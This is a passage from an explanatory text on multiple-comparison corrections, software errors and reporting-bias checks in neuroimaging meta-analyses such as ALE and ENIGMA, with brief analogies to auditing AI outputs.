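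The large real cluster helps the false ones pass the correction, just as 20 undisputed rows in Ioannidis's table helped the result for relatives' grey matter pass. Someone had to add those rows, but any strong effect in a brain map adds hundreds or thousands of significant voxels by itself. Eickhoff and colleagues point out that whether a voxel at the back of the brain is significant can therefore depend on how strongly studies converge at the front.

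Controlling the family-wise error rate (FWER) at 5% limits the chance of any false voxel to 5%. It also limits the chance of any false cluster to 5%, because a false cluster must contain at least one false voxel. Limiting the percentage of false voxels doesn't limit the percentage of false clusters in the same way, because clusters differ in size.

Passing the cluster-level test is evidence that a cluster as a whole is larger than chance would produce, but it doesn't show that any particular voxel in the cluster is significant. Eickhoff and colleagues give the example of a cluster that spans the anterior insula and the neighbouring inferior frontal gyrus. Researchers can't conclude from this cluster that studies converge in both regions. They also can't claim significance for its peak, though papers often report peaks as if they were individually significant.

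Researchers should control the error rate for the unit they make claims about. If they report brain areas, the error to control is a falsely reported area, however many voxels it contains. The same rule applies to AI audits. Suppose auditors test individual prompts and flag 200 of them. Of these, 190 are real failures on fraud, and the other ten are false alarms, one in each of ten other harm categories. Only 5% of the flagged prompts are false alarms, but if the auditors report every category that contains a flagged prompt, ten of the eleven reported categories are false.

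### Testing the corrections on simulated data

Eickhoff and colleagues measured how much this matters by simulating 122,500 meta-analyses, 500 for each of 245 set-ups. Each meta-analysis had 5 to 30 experiments. Up to ten of those experiments had a peak near a chosen point in the left frontal lobe, scattered by a few millimetres as real peaks are. They drew the other peaks at random from about 7,200 real experiments in BrainMap, a database of published coordinates.

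The researchers applied all three corrections, plus an uncorrected threshold of 0.001 with a minimum cluster size of 200 mm³. The uncorrected threshold detected the true location most often, followed by cluster-level FWER, voxel-level FDR and voxel-level FWER. Both FWER methods produced very few clusters elsewhere, while the uncorrected threshold produced many, and more as the number of experiments grew. With voxel-level FDR, the number of extra clusters grew with the number of experiments that had a peak at the true location. This is expected because FDR limits the proportion of false positives among significant voxels, so more true positives allow more false ones.

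Voxel-level FDR had less power than cluster-level FWER and produced more spurious clusters. Eickhoff and colleagues advise against it and recommend cluster-level FWER. Some of the extra clusters were not strictly false positives, because peaks drawn from BrainMap converge on frequently reported regions such as the insula. But they would still mislead anyone who took them as findings about the meta-analysis's topic.

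Eickhoff and colleagues also used the simulation to estimate how many experiments a meta-analysis needs, since in a small one a single experiment can produce a significant cluster almost alone. With cluster-level FWER, 17 experiments were needed before the most influential one contributed, on average, less than half of a spurious cluster's score and the top two less than 80%. They rounded this up and recommended about 20.

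Twenty experiments are not enough to find most effects. For ALE, the size of an effect is the proportion of all experiments on the topic that would report a peak at the location. If a meta-analysis samples *N* experiments, its power is

power = Σ P(*x* of the *N* experiments have the peak) × P(ALE detects it, given *x*)

where the sum runs over *x* from 1 to *N*. The first term is a binomial probability, and the simulation supplies the second. With 17 experiments, power reaches 80% for effects present in about a third of the literature. An effect present in a fifth needs more than 30 experiments. In the real meta-analyses that Eickhoff and colleagues examined, proportions of 20% to 25% were much more common than 40% or above, so a meta-analysis that just meets the minimum will often miss a typical effect.

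Even these figures may be optimistic. The simulation scattered peaks around the true location in a Gaussian pattern, which is also what ALE assumes. It used data only from healthy adults performing tasks, whereas many meta-analyses compare patients with controls. *ALE meta-analyses of voxel-based morphometry studies* describes a similar simulation for studies of brain structure, using data from 4,270 experiments.

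### Errors in the software

GingerALE, the standard program for ALE, implemented two of the three corrections incorrectly. Its developers described the errors in a technical report, *Implementation errors in the GingerALE Software* (Eickhoff, Laird and colleagues, 2016).

The first error in GingerALE affected voxel-level false discovery rate (FDR) correction. The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure requires sorted p-values, but the software's sorting code left some high values among the low ones, which made the threshold too lenient. Every version had this error until the developers corrected it in May 2015.

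The second error affected cluster-level FWER from 2012 until April 2016. The program recorded the size of every cluster in each random map, when it should have recorded only the size of the largest. A real cluster therefore had to be larger than 95% of all random clusters, instead of larger than the largest cluster in 95% of random maps. This corrected for the number of voxels but not for the number of clusters. If a random map contained ten independent clusters, the chance that at least one would pass was about 40% instead of 5%.

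In a 2013 paper, Tench and colleagues moved the 173 face-perception peaks to random positions, ran GingerALE with FDR control at 5%, and repeated this 100 times. Because no convergence was real, the program should have found clusters in at most about five of the 100 data sets, but it found a median of three clusters per data set. Tench and colleagues suggested that the huge number of voxel tests might be responsible. Every version of GingerALE at that time had the sorting error, which probably explains much of the result. The developers first suspected the error in 2015, when a user's simulations gave inconsistent output. Running an analysis program on data with no real effect is a simple way to check its error rate, and would work equally well for software that audits AI results.

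When researchers repeated their analyses, some published findings almost disappeared. Garrison, Done and Simons, in *Interpretation of published meta-analytical studies affected by implementation errors in the GingerALE*, re-ran two of their own meta-analyses, one on how the brain responds when rewards differ from expectation (prediction error) and one on hallucinations:

| Analysis | Experiments | Peaks originally reported | Peaks with corrected FDR | Peaks with cluster-level FWER |
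|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction error | 35 | 33 | 4 | 5 |
| Auditory verbal hallucinations | 16 | 31 | 0 | 3 |
| Visual hallucinations | 7 | 10 | 0 | 3 |

The three surviving peaks for visual hallucinations are weak evidence, since one or two experiments can easily dominate a meta-analysis of seven.

In other cases, the results changed less. *Meta-analysis of psychophysiological interactions* (Smith and Delgado, 2016) lost three of the brain areas it had reported from 284 studies of connectivity, but kept its main conclusions. Garrigan, Adlam and Langdon (2016) re-ran their analysis in *Corrigendum to "The neural correlates of moral decision-making"*, and the change affected the two smallest clusters. A re-analysis of studies on tone of voice in *Demonstration and validation of Kernel Density Estimation for spatial meta-analyses* found all the main areas again, but none of the differences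 between emotional and linguistic uses of tone.

Garrison and colleagues estimate that several hundred published papers used the faulty versions. Yeung mentions at least four published corrections in *The reverberation of implementation errors in a neuroimaging meta-analytic software package*. Outsiders can't easily check the rest. Yeung, Robertson and colleagues surveyed 603 ALE papers from 2010 to 2019 and found that 94% shared neither the input file nor the resulting map.

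The developers argue that a wrong threshold doesn't necessarily invalidate a paper, because any threshold is partly arbitrary. Garrison and colleagues add that the errors didn't change the peak locations or ALE scores, and that in their data the scores correlated at 0.91 with the number of contributing studies. That correlation is almost guaranteed, because an ALE score is nearly the sum of the studies' contributions. Readers can still use the scores to see which areas studies report most often, but the scores don't support the claim that 31 peaks for auditory hallucinations had passed a 5% correction.

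### How practice changed

Yeung, Robertson and colleagues surveyed a decade of papers, of which 54.4% used voxel-level FDR and 33.8% used cluster-level FWER. FDR's share was above 80% in the early years, but cluster-level FWER overtook it in 2016, when the simulation and the report on the software errors both appeared. GingerALE also made cluster-level FWER its default that year. The survey can't separate the effect of the advice from that of the new default, which also affects researchers who never read the advice.

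Sample sizes, however, showed no upward trend over the decade. Only 309 of the 603 papers reported how many experiments went into each analysis, and 41% of those averaged fewer than 17.

Papers that cited the error report did not always follow its advice. Yeung examined 64 papers that cited the report to justify a statistical threshold and judged seven of the citations wrong. One paper cited it in support of voxel-level FDR, which the report advises against.

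### Two other approaches

Although FDR fails at the voxel level, Tench and colleagues showed that a tolerable share of errors can be set for clusters instead. Their false cluster discovery rate compares the average number of clusters in randomised data with the number in the real data at each threshold. The software picks the most lenient threshold, up to 0.05, at which the first number is at most 5% of the second. To make the computation manageable, it tests only at the reported peaks, which reduces about 100,000 tests to a few hundred.

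The choice of unit made a large difference in Tench and colleagues' analysis of studies on painful heat. At the threshold where an area in the left parietal lobe became significant, the estimated share of false results was 3.5% for peaks but 35% for clusters. In 1,000 data sets with no real convergence, the new method found no clusters. When Tench and colleagues kept nine real clusters and randomised the other peaks, it found extra clusters in 10% of data sets. GingerALE did so in more than half, but this comparison favours the new method because GingerALE still had its sorting error.

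SDM-PSI, the method of Albajes-Eizagirre and colleagues, replaces the null hypothesis itself. It tests whether the average effect at a voxel is zero, which is what most readers assume a brain map shows. *Which software packages did researchers use to meta-analyze fMRI data?*, a survey of papers from 2019 to 2024, found it the second most used package after GingerALE. Since most studies publish only peaks, SDM-PSI has to reconstruct the missing data:

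1. For each study and voxel, it sets a lower and an upper limit on the effect. At a reported peak, both limits equal the reported effect. Far from any peak, the effect must lie between the negative and positive thresholds for significance, or the study would have reported it.
2. It estimates the most likely effect and fills in each study's map several times with different values inside the limits, so that the variation between versions reflects the uncertainty.
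3. It creates artificial scans for individual participants that reproduce each study's map.
4. It randomly reassigns participants to the patient and control groups, repeats the whole meta-analysis and records the highest value in the resulting map. After many repetitions, it compares the real map with those maxima.

Albajes-Eizagirre and colleagues tested the error rate with 1,158 real brain scans, which they divided at random into fictitious patients and controls. They ran 1,600 meta-analyses, all with a target FWER of 5%. Testing single voxels produced false findings in 1% of meta-analyses or fewer, which suggests low power. Testing cluster mass produced them in 19% of small meta-analyses of small studies. The recommended option, threshold-free cluster enhancement, scores each voxel by the strength of its own signal and of the signal around it. Its error rate was 8% in that setting, the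 hardest of those tested, and 1% or less in the others. In *Evaluation of thresholding methods for activation likelihood estimation meta‐analysis via large‐scale simulations*, Frahm and colleagues (2022) report that, for ALE, threshold-free cluster enhancement is no better than cluster-level FWER and takes much more computation.

SDM-PSI's weak point is how much missing data it has to estimate. Albajes-Eizagirre and colleagues tested it on ten studies of responses to fearful faces with full data available. From peaks alone, it found every active cluster but only 38% of the active voxels. With the full image from one of the ten studies, it found 98% of the voxels. This was a single example, but it suggests that sharing images may improve a brain map more than any refinement of the correction.

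### Current advice

In May 2026, developers of the most used methods, including ALE and SDM-PSI, published a joint checklist of 15 criteria (Radua, Fortea and colleagues, 2026, *Evaluating the methodological quality of coordinate-based meta-analyses*). Authors should comment on each criterion, especially those they don't meet. A meta-analysis should include at least 17 independent data sets, though studies of brain structure might need 23. Each included study should have used the same threshold across the whole brain, because a more lenient threshold in a favoured region would undermine the assumption that peaks could fall anywhere.

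The checklist has no criterion for statistical significance because Radua and colleagues feared that one would encourage researchers to try different methods until a result passed. They want journals to accept large meta-analyses that find nothing after correction, but they couldn't agree on what such a paper should contain. Uncorrected results would include some false positives, but showing results at several thresholds would avoid sharply dividing brain areas into significant and non-significant.

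None of the 15 criteria covers correction across multiple meta-analyses in the same paper. ALE papers in the survey by Yeung, Robertson and colleagues reported an average of 4.2 meta-analyses each. If four independent analyses each have a cluster-level FWER of 5% and no convergence is real, the chance of at least one false cluster in the paper is about 19%. Smith and Delgado originally corrected for this by dividing 0.05 by eight, because they tested four comparisons in both directions. In their re-analysis, they returned to 0.05 for each test and said that stricter thresholds are rare in the field.

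## Checks for missing and selected findings in brain research

Corrections for multiple tests work only if the p-values are valid, and a p-value is valid only if researchers would have reported the result whatever it was. If they ran several analyses and reported the most striking one, its p-value is too small, and a stricter threshold may not compensate.

Suppose that 15 equally large studies measure a brain structure that doesn't differ between patients and controls. Each team analyses its data in three independent ways and reports the analysis in which the patients' structure looks smallest. The lowest of three such results is on average 0.85 standard errors below zero, which would hardly stand out in one study. Pooling studies cancels chance errors, but this selection biases every study in the same direction, so a meta-analysis of all 15 would typically have a *z* of 0.85 × √15, or about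 3.3. The p-value would be about 0.001, which is below the Bonferroni limit of 0.00122 for 41 tests. Real teams would have to try more than three analyses to get this result, because different analyses of the same scans tend to give similar results.

### Unpublished studies, unreported outcomes and selected analyses

Ioannidis describes three practices that leave too many significant results in print. In publication bias, a whole study stays unpublished because it found nothing significant. In selective outcome reporting, a team measures many brain structures and reports only those that differ. In selective analysis reporting, a team analyses the same structure in several ways and reports the one that gives a significant difference.

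Ioannidis doubts that unpublished studies are the main problem in research on brain volumes. Most teams measure several structures and often have at least one significant result to publish, if only by chance, so they are more likely to leave out some structures than to leave a whole study unpublished. In depression, for instance, 31 data sets report hippocampus volume but only six report the putamen and seven the orbitofrontal cortex, although a whole-brain scan shows all three. Some teams were probably interested only in the hippocampus, but others may have measured everything and left out the structures that didn't differ.

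Selective analysis is possible because researchers can choose which anatomical definition to use for a brain structure's boundary, which confounders to adjust for, such as age or medication, and which participants to exclude. A rater who outlines the structure by hand may also know which scans come from patients.

Selection can also remove significant findings. *Why are psychiatric imaging methods clinically unreliable* (Borgwardt, Radua and colleagues, 2012) warns that researchers may dismiss a difference in an unexpected region as an artefact and change the analysis until it disappears. If every study leaves out a finding, a meta-analysis cannot recover it.

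### Funnel plots, Egger's regression and trim-and-fill

A funnel plot shows each study's effect against its precision. Small studies scatter widely and large ones cluster near the average, so without bias the points form a symmetrical funnel. If small studies with weak effects stay unpublished, one side of the funnel's wide end is empty.

Egger's regression tests for this asymmetry. It fits a straight line to the studies:

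effect / SE = *a* + *b* × (1 / SE)

Multiplying by the standard error gives effect = *b* + *a* × SE. If small and large studies report the same average effect, *a* is zero and *b* is that effect. If *a* differs significantly from zero, the reported effect depends on study size.

Trim-and-fill goes further and estimates a corrected average:

1. It removes the most extreme studies from the fuller side of the funnel until the rest look symmetrical.
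2. It calculates a new average from the studies that remain.
3. It puts the removed studies back, adds an invented mirror image of each on the other side of the new average, and averages the whole set.

Egger's regression and trim-and-fill both treat funnel-plot asymmetry as a sign of missing studies, but it can have other causes. If small studies recruit more severely ill patients, the true effects in those studies may be larger. Egger's regression then wrongly indicates that studies are missing, and trim-and-fill adds estimates for studies that never existed.

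The methods can also miss bias. Ioannidis considers them unsuitable for brain volumes, because almost all the studies are small and the tests work poorly with fewer than 10 to 20 studies. The 41 meta-analyses he examined have a median of ten data sets. If every study is small and every team selects its results to a similar degree, the whole funnel plot shifts sideways but stays symmetrical.

Researchers still use Egger's test on sets of about that size. *Meta-Analysis of Brain Volumetric Abnormalities in Patients with Remitted Major Depressive Disorder* applied it to several brain areas, with 11 data sets in the main analysis, and found significant asymmetry only in the left insula. The test may have missed asymmetry in the other areas because they had too few studies, and the left insula result could be a false positive because several areas were tested.

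Another method, p-uniform, estimates the effect from the significant results alone, without using a funnel plot. Among those results, p-values calculated against the true effect should be spread evenly, so the estimate is the effect size that produces an even spread. *Meta-analysis using effect size distributions of only statistically significant studies* reports simulations in which p-uniform generally does better than trim-and-fill.

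### Fail-safe N

Researchers can also ask how many hidden studies it would take to overturn a result. Robert Rosenthal proposed this number, the fail-safe N, in 1979. For *k* studies with a combined *z* of *Z* (the sum of their *z*-values divided by √*k*), it is

*N* = *k*(*Z* / 1.645)² − *k*

where 1.645 is the one-sided limit for significance at 0.05. Acar, Seurinck and colleagues (2018), in *Assessing robustness against potential publication bias in Activation Likelihood Estimation (ALE) meta-analyses*, work through an example with 19 studies of whether teachers' expectations affect pupils' intelligence scores. The combined *z* is 2.44, so *N* is about 23. Rosenthal suggested that a robust result should have an *N* of at least 5*k* + 10, which is 105 here, so this one is fragile.

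The formula assumes that the unpublished studies have an average *z* of zero. But if there were no effect and only significant positive results were published, the unpublished ones would have an average *z* of about −0.11. About 13 unpublished studies, rather than 23, would then be enough to overturn the result.

Rosenthal's formula doesn't work for ALE because ALE doesn't compute an average effect that null studies could dilute. A study without peaks contributes zero at every voxel, so null studies don't change the ALE scores or the result, however many are added. Acar and colleagues instead add "noise studies", which have peaks at random places in the grey matter, with sample sizes and numbers of peaks taken from the real studies. The extra peaks raise the threshold for significance. A cluster's fail-safe N is the largest number of noise studies that can be added while the cluster remains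 significant.

Acar and colleagues set two limits for this number. The lower limit is a guess at how many studies are really missing. They cite an estimate that for every 100 published studies of normal brain function, between 5 and 30 studies without peaks go unpublished. They use the upper figure, which gives about 11 missing studies for their example meta-analysis of 38 finger-tapping studies. The upper limit guards against clusters that depend on very few studies. If 33 studies contribute to a cluster and researchers want that to be at least 10% of all studies, the limit is 33/0.10 − 38, or 292 noise studies.

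One of the ten clusters in the finger-tapping data disappeared before the lower limit. It was in the pars opercularis, a frontal area involved in speech. Three others survived 15, 27 and 51 noise studies, respectively, and the remaining six were still significant at their upper limits.

A very high number isn't entirely reassuring. In simulations where only three studies had peaks near the same point, and the number of peaks per study varied realistically, the cluster survived an average of 30 to 41 noise studies. Three studies that agree by chance, or because the researchers all looked in the same place, could therefore seem robust. Acar and colleagues state that their measure doesn't show whether any studies are missing. It also uses the published peaks as reported, so it doesn't protect against selective analysis.

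### Sample size and the number of peaks

Larger studies have more power and should find more peaks. If small studies report just as many, they may have used more lenient analyses, or small studies with few peaks may have stayed unpublished.

*Potential Reporting Bias in fMRI Studies of the Brain* (David, Ware and colleagues, 2013) tested whether larger studies report more peaks, as expected, in functional imaging, which measures brain activity. It used 94 meta-analyses with 1,778 data sets and calculated the correlation between sample size and number of peaks within each meta-analysis. The combined correlation was 0.005, with an interval from −0.165 to 0.175. Across the meta-analyses themselves, the correlation between total sample size and number of peaks was 0.62.

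David and colleagues also tested an explanation other than selective reporting. Neighbouring clusters can merge as a sample grows, so authors who list only three peaks per cluster would report fewer peaks. But when the team simulated 400 studies of a memory task, the number of clusters still rose, from 4 with 10 participants to 10 with 50 and 24 with 100. In a sample of 40 real papers, they found no sign that large and small studies counted peaks differently.

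The simulation gave four clusters with both 10 and 20 participants. Half of the real studies had between 10 and 17 participants, a range in which the simulation predicts almost no increase, so a correlation near zero is less suspicious than it seems. The few large studies provide stronger evidence. None of those with more than 45 participants reported more than 25 peaks, and most reported fewer than ten. The median across all studies was eight.

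Fusar-Poli, Radua and colleagues (2014), in *Evidence of reporting biases in voxel-based morphometry (VBM) studies*, applied the same idea to voxel-based studies of brain structure. The 324 studies they examined, from 47 meta-analyses, ranged from 12 to 545 participants, with a median of 47, so they offer a better test of whether sample size affects the number of peaks reported. That number rose by only 2% for every ten additional participants. At that rate, a study with 100 more participants would report about 22% more peaks, far fewer than its extra statistical power should produce.

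The individual studies reported a median of six peaks, while the meta-analyses reported a median of three, despite a median sample of 534. Fusar-Poli and colleagues interpret this as a sign that single studies report too many peaks. But most of these meta-analyses test for convergence, so they can miss real peaks.

Fusar-Poli and colleagues also looked for factors that might change the relationship between sample size and the number of peaks. Larger samples were associated with more peaks in studies that controlled the FWER, but not in studies that controlled the FDR, studies published after 2008, or studies with six authors or fewer. The team warns that some of these differences could be chance findings, given how many factors they tried. Overall, they found weaker evidence of bias than Ioannidis had found for preselected regions. One likely reason is that automated whole-brain software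 leaves researchers fewer choices.

A plot of the number of peaks against sample size is easy to misread. *Brain mechanisms of oral multisensory processing related to oral health* made this plot for six studies, found no clear relationship, and took that as reassuring because small studies didn't report more peaks than large ones. David and colleagues treated the lack of a relationship as a warning sign. Six studies are also too few to reveal a relationship unless it is very strong.

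### The excess significance test

Ioannidis and Trikalinos (2007), in *An exploratory test for an excess of significant findings*, proposed comparing the number of significant results with the number that the studies had the power to find. Four studies with 25% power each should produce one significant result on average. If all four are significant, some results are probably missing or altered. The steps are:

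1. Assume a true effect, usually the average from the meta-analysis.
2. Calculate each study's power to detect it.
3. Add up the powers to get the expected number of significant results, *E*.
4. Compare *E* with the observed number, *O*.

For *n* studies, the comparison can use

*A* = (*O* − *E*)² / *E* + (*O* − *E*)² / (*n* − *E*)

which is significant at 0.05 when it exceeds 3.84.

The 41 meta-analyses in Ioannidis contain 461 data sets, 142 of them with significant results. If the average effects are correct, the expected number is only 78.5, which gives a test statistic of *A* = 61.9. But selective reporting inflates average effects, which makes the studies look more powerful than they are. Ioannidis therefore repeated the calculation with every effect halved, and the expected number fell to 37.1.

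| Group of data sets | Number | Significant | Expected at observed effects | Expected at half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 41 meta-analyses | 461 | 142 | 78.5 | 37.1 |
| Hippocampus | 138 | 44 | 28.5 | 11.9 |
| Amygdala | 82 | 32 | 4.7 | 4.3 |
| Lateral ventricles | 35 | 15 | 14 | 3.5 |
| First-episode schizophrenia | 48 | 26 | 22.3 | 7.2 |
| Post-traumatic stress disorder | 44 | 17 | 4.8 | 2.8 |

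Testing many meta-analyses for bias is itself a multiple comparisons problem. If the true effects equal the observed ones, 16 of the 41 meta-analyses have significantly more positive results than expected, and seven still do after Bonferroni correction. If the true effects are half as large, 27 do, and 14 still do after correction.

The largest relative excess is in the amygdala, a structure involved in emotion, where 32 of 82 tests were significant and only 4.7 were expected to be. The expected number is barely above the four false positives that chance would produce, because most of the average effects are close to zero. For so many results to be significant when the averages are near zero, some studies must have found a larger amygdala in patients and others a smaller one. Suppressing results in one direction wouldn't produce this pattern. Either researchers favoured significant differences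 in either direction, or the amygdala really differs between samples, perhaps because of medication.

An excess of significant results isn't enough to tell whether researchers hid negative results or changed analyses to make them positive, but changing analyses can produce the same excess with far fewer results. Ioannidis estimates that, assuming the observed effect sizes, it would take about 600 suppressed negative results to produce the whole excess, or 64 negative results turned positive. The figure of 600 looks too high, since 142 significant results at the expected rate of 17% imply about 834 data sets, of which about 370 would be unpublished. Even with the lower figure, turning a negative result positive distorts the literature several times as much as hiding it.

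### A result that passes correction but not this check

The smaller right hippocampus in post-traumatic stress disorder is one of the 11 results in the 41-row table that passed Bonferroni correction. The average effect is −0.28, with a p-value of about 0.00015.

The result comes from 15 data sets that average 17 patients and 21 controls. A study of that size has about a 13% chance of detecting an effect of 0.28, so about 1.9 of the 15 should have been significant, but eight were. If every study had its expected power, the chance of eight or more significant results would be about 0.0002. For eight to be typical, the true effect would have to be about 0.67, more than twice the average these studies report.

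The p-value of 0.00015 passes the Bonferroni correction for 41 results, but the correction assumes that the p-value is valid, and the count of significant studies suggests that it isn't. A stricter threshold wouldn't solve this, because selection biases the estimate itself, and a meta-analysis of more studies with the same bias would have an even smaller p-value. The hippocampus may still be smaller in people with the disorder, but the table can't establish by how much, or how strong the evidence is.

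### Objections to the test

The most serious objection to the test is that it assumes one true effect for all the studies in a meta-analysis, but effects may differ between samples (heterogeneity). When power is low, such differences produce extra significant results even without bias, because a study of a sample with a large effect has a good chance of detecting it.

This matters for the right hippocampus, where the I² is 63%. If all of that variation is real, the true effects have a standard deviation of about 0.43, and the expected number of significant results rises from 1.9 to about 4.4. The chance of eight or more significant results rises from 0.0002 to about 0.04, which is much weaker evidence of bias. But variation this large would mean that the hippocampus is larger than normal in about a quarter of the patient populations studied, which is hard to believe.

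Ioannidis found that the excess was larger where studies disagreed more, with a correlation of 0.63 between the excess and I². In his table, the 19 meta-analyses with an I² above 50% have 93 significant results where about 37 were expected. The other 22 have 49 where about 41 were expected, a difference that chance could easily explain. Nearly all of the excess therefore comes from meta-analyses in which the true effect may vary between studies.

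Ioannidis replies that real variation wouldn't necessarily make so many studies significant, and that in genetics heterogeneity has often turned out to be a sign of bias. Selection can create heterogeneity if some teams select their results and others don't. But real variation would also produce an excess of significant results, so the reply doesn't settle the matter. The 78.5 is best read as the number of significant results to expect if each meta-analysis has one true effect, and the gap between 78.5 and 142 as an upper estimate of the bias at the observed effects.

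Ioannidis later helped to develop a version of the excess significance test that allows for real variation between studies, described in *Detecting publication selection bias through excess statistical significance* (Stanley, Doucouliagos and colleagues, 2021). This version uses the estimated variance between studies to calculate the expected number of significant results. In the paper's simulations, tests of this kind often detected bias better than Egger's regression.

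If bias causes some of the heterogeneity, correcting for heterogeneity hides some of the bias. Replication Index's *Power Failure* (2026), a post on a statistics blog, compared the new test with the caliper test and the incredibility test in simulated literatures where the true effects varied widely. The caliper test looks for a surplus of results just past the threshold for significance. The incredibility test, which the blog's author devised, estimates each study's power from that study's own result.

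| Share of non-significant results missing | Test of Stanley and colleagues | Caliper test | Incredibility test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 95% | 98% | 100% |
| 80% | 30% | 88% | 98% |

The percentages are how often each test detected the bias. All three tests had low power when half of the non-significant results were missing. The simulations used a single average effect and sample size, so they don't show how the tests would rank on data like the brain volumes.

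Low power is a problem for the original test as well. In a meta-analysis of ten data sets with 17% power each, the test would find a significant excess only if at least five data sets had significant results. If bias doubled the rate of significant results to 34%, the test would detect it only about 23% of the time. Ioannidis accepts this and recommends the test mainly for whole fields. In a single small meta-analysis, a negative result doesn't rule out bias.

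The expected number of significant results also depends on the assumed effect size. In first-episode schizophrenia, the 26 significant results are close to the 22.3 expected if the true effects match the observed ones, but far above the 7.2 expected if they are half as large. Ioannidis used both assumptions, which shows how much the result depends on the choice but not which assumption is right. For the whole table, the excess is significant under both. In the 22 more consistent meta-analyses, halving the effects would bring back an excess, because the expected number would fall from about 41 to about 19.

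The statistician Richard Morey rejects the test altogether in BayesFactor's *Statistical alchemy and the "test for excess significance"* (2015). He argues that adding up the studies' powers gives the right expected number of significant results only under assumptions about when researchers stop running studies. Suppose a laboratory repeats an experiment with 50% power until it gets a non-significant result, and then publishes everything. If that takes five experiments, exactly four are significant, although the formula predicts 2.5.

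Greg Francis, a psychologist who has used the test, replied in the comments that the formula is correct on average over all the sets such a laboratory would produce. Most of those sets would have fewer than five experiments, with fewer significant results. Morey answered that researchers apply the test to a set of known size, so the average over other sizes is irrelevant. Both calculations are right, and the disagreement is over which one matters. Morey's objection is strong for a series of experiments from one laboratory, but weaker for 461 data sets from many separate teams, where the size of each set depends mostly on what had been published when someone did the meta-analysis.

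### Preventing selection

Because these checks can only suggest what is missing, researchers have also tried to prevent selection. Ioannidis recommends that teams register their protocols in advance and join large multicentre studies, which consortia have since made common. Borgwardt and colleagues responded to his findings with ten guidelines. Under these guidelines, researchers who study selected regions should report whole-brain results first and correct for all the selected regions together instead of one at a time. They should state how many analyses they ran and why, and ideally analyse the data without knowing which group each participant belongs to. Reviewers should examine the methods of a study that finds an expected difference as strictly as those of a study that finds none.

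## Comparisons across disorders that report every region

Consortia have put much of this advice into practice. ENIGMA began in 2009, after small studies of genes and the brain had repeatedly failed to replicate, and within about ten years it had more than 1,400 scientists in 43 countries. Its usual procedure gives research teams few chances to select their results:

1. A working group for one disorder invites teams that already have scans of patients and controls.
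2. Each team processes its own scans with the same program, FreeSurfer, and the same quality checks.
3. The program measures every region on a fixed list.
4. Each team fits the same regression to every region, or sends its participants' measurements to a central group that does so.
5. The working group combines the results of all the teams and publishes the average for every region.

A participating team can't leave out regions that didn't differ or redraw a structure's boundary until a difference appears. The analysis includes the team's data even if they show no difference. The procedure therefore limits all three practices that could explain the excess of significant results in the older literature. The working group still chooses which covariates and subgroups to analyse, though some groups now register those choices in advance.

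### Depression before and after

Schmaal and colleagues tested nine measures in depression and published all nine:

| Measure | Effect size (95% interval) | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Hippocampus | −0.144 (−0.225 to −0.064) | 0.00046 |
| Amygdala | −0.060 (−0.132 to 0.011) | 0.097 |
| Lateral ventricles | 0.056 (−0.017 to 0.129) | 0.130 |
| Thalamus | −0.044 (−0.119 to 0.031) | 0.250 |
| Nucleus accumbens | −0.019 (−0.085 to 0.047) | 0.569 |
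| Total volume inside the skull | −0.029 (−0.131 to 0.073) | 0.575 |
| Caudate nucleus | −0.023 (−0.121 to 0.074) | 0.641 |
| Putamen | 0.012 (−0.054 to 0.078) | 0.722 |
| Globus pallidus | −0.001 (−0.067 to 0.065) | 0.972 |

Only the hippocampus is significant at the Bonferroni threshold of 0.05/9, or 0.0056. Its effect is about a third of the −0.41 in the older literature, and the two confidence intervals don't overlap. Heterogeneity between studies is also lower, with an I² of 25% instead of 51%.

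The estimate for the putamen changed even more. Six older data sets gave an average of −0.48, which passed two of the four corrections for multiple tests in the table of 41 meta-analyses: BH and, narrowly, BY. In ENIGMA the difference is almost exactly zero, and the interval largely rules out a reduction of more than 0.05.

Factors other than selective reporting could also explain the smaller effects. Small clinical studies may have recruited people who were more severely ill than those in ENIGMA. Some ENIGMA samples came from the community or primary care, according to *Response to Dr Fried & Dr Kievit, and Dr Malhi et al*, the working group's reply to its critics. But the hippocampus effect was only −0.17 in people with recurrent depression and −0.20 in those who first became ill by the age of 21. Schmaal and colleagues also found no relationship between symptom severity and the volume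 of any region. Differences in severity therefore seem unlikely to explain the whole gap between −0.14 and −0.41. Differences in how researchers measured the hippocampus may explain some of it.

### Biases that remain

Selection can still affect which cohorts join. None of the groups that Schmaal and colleagues approached refused to take part, but those groups may not have been typical. Across ENIGMA, the head of each cohort approves each project separately, so a cohort can contribute to one analysis and not to another.

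Diagnostic methods also vary, because most teams had collected their data before joining, with different interviews and questionnaires. A common processing protocol can't make those assessments uniform.

Scanners and their settings also differ between sites. Boedhoe, van Rooij and Hoogman (2020), in *Subcortical Brain Volume, Regional Cortical Thickness, and Cortical Surface Area Across Disorders*, used a statistical model that allowed for differences between sites, and repeated their main comparisons separately for scanners with weaker and stronger magnets. The results were mostly stable, but too few sites had recorded other settings to check them in a similar way. Each site also did its own quality control, largely by detecting outliers automatically, which could miss subtle problems such as slight head movement.

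Medication may be the largest problem. Kumar, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Copy number variants reveal divergent genetic and diagnostic cortical signatures*, compared published results for eight disorders. They found that differences in the average thickness of the cortex, the brain's folded outer layer, were eight times as large in medicated groups as in unmedicated ones. Total cortical surface area showed no such contrast. The medication may affect thickness directly, or people who take it may have more severe or longer-lasting illness. In either case, a larger sample would narrow the confidence interval, but the estimate would still partly reflect something other than the diagnosis.

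*Cross-disorder comparison of brain structures among 4836 individuals with mental disorders* provides a check on ENIGMA's results that doesn't depend on teams volunteering, because it started from every clinical brain scan in the eastern half of Denmark in 2019. The effects it found for separate diagnoses were mostly in the same direction as ENIGMA's but smaller. However, its controls were people whose doctors had sent them for a scan, often because of a possible brain condition, so they may have differed less from the patients than healthy volunteers would.

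The Danish results also depended heavily on whom the researchers included. When they excluded patients who had neurological conditions or took neurological medication, the difference in average cortical thickness between all patients and controls grew from −0.04 to −0.18. The study reports results under three sets of criteria, which gave 14, 15 and 9 significant differences within separate diagnoses after correction.

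### Correlating the results for seven disorders

The comparison of seven disorders across 41 regions uses only ENIGMA results. The researchers took effect sizes from 12 published analyses of attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder (ADHD), autism, bipolar disorder, epilepsy, depression, obsessive-compulsive disorder (OCD) and schizophrenia. These analyses covered 24,360 patients and 37,425 controls in total. Seven of the regions are deep structures, each measured by volume. The other 34 are areas of the cortex, each measured by both thickness and surface area. A full list for one disorder therefore has 75 effect sizes, each averaged over the left and right sides of the brain.

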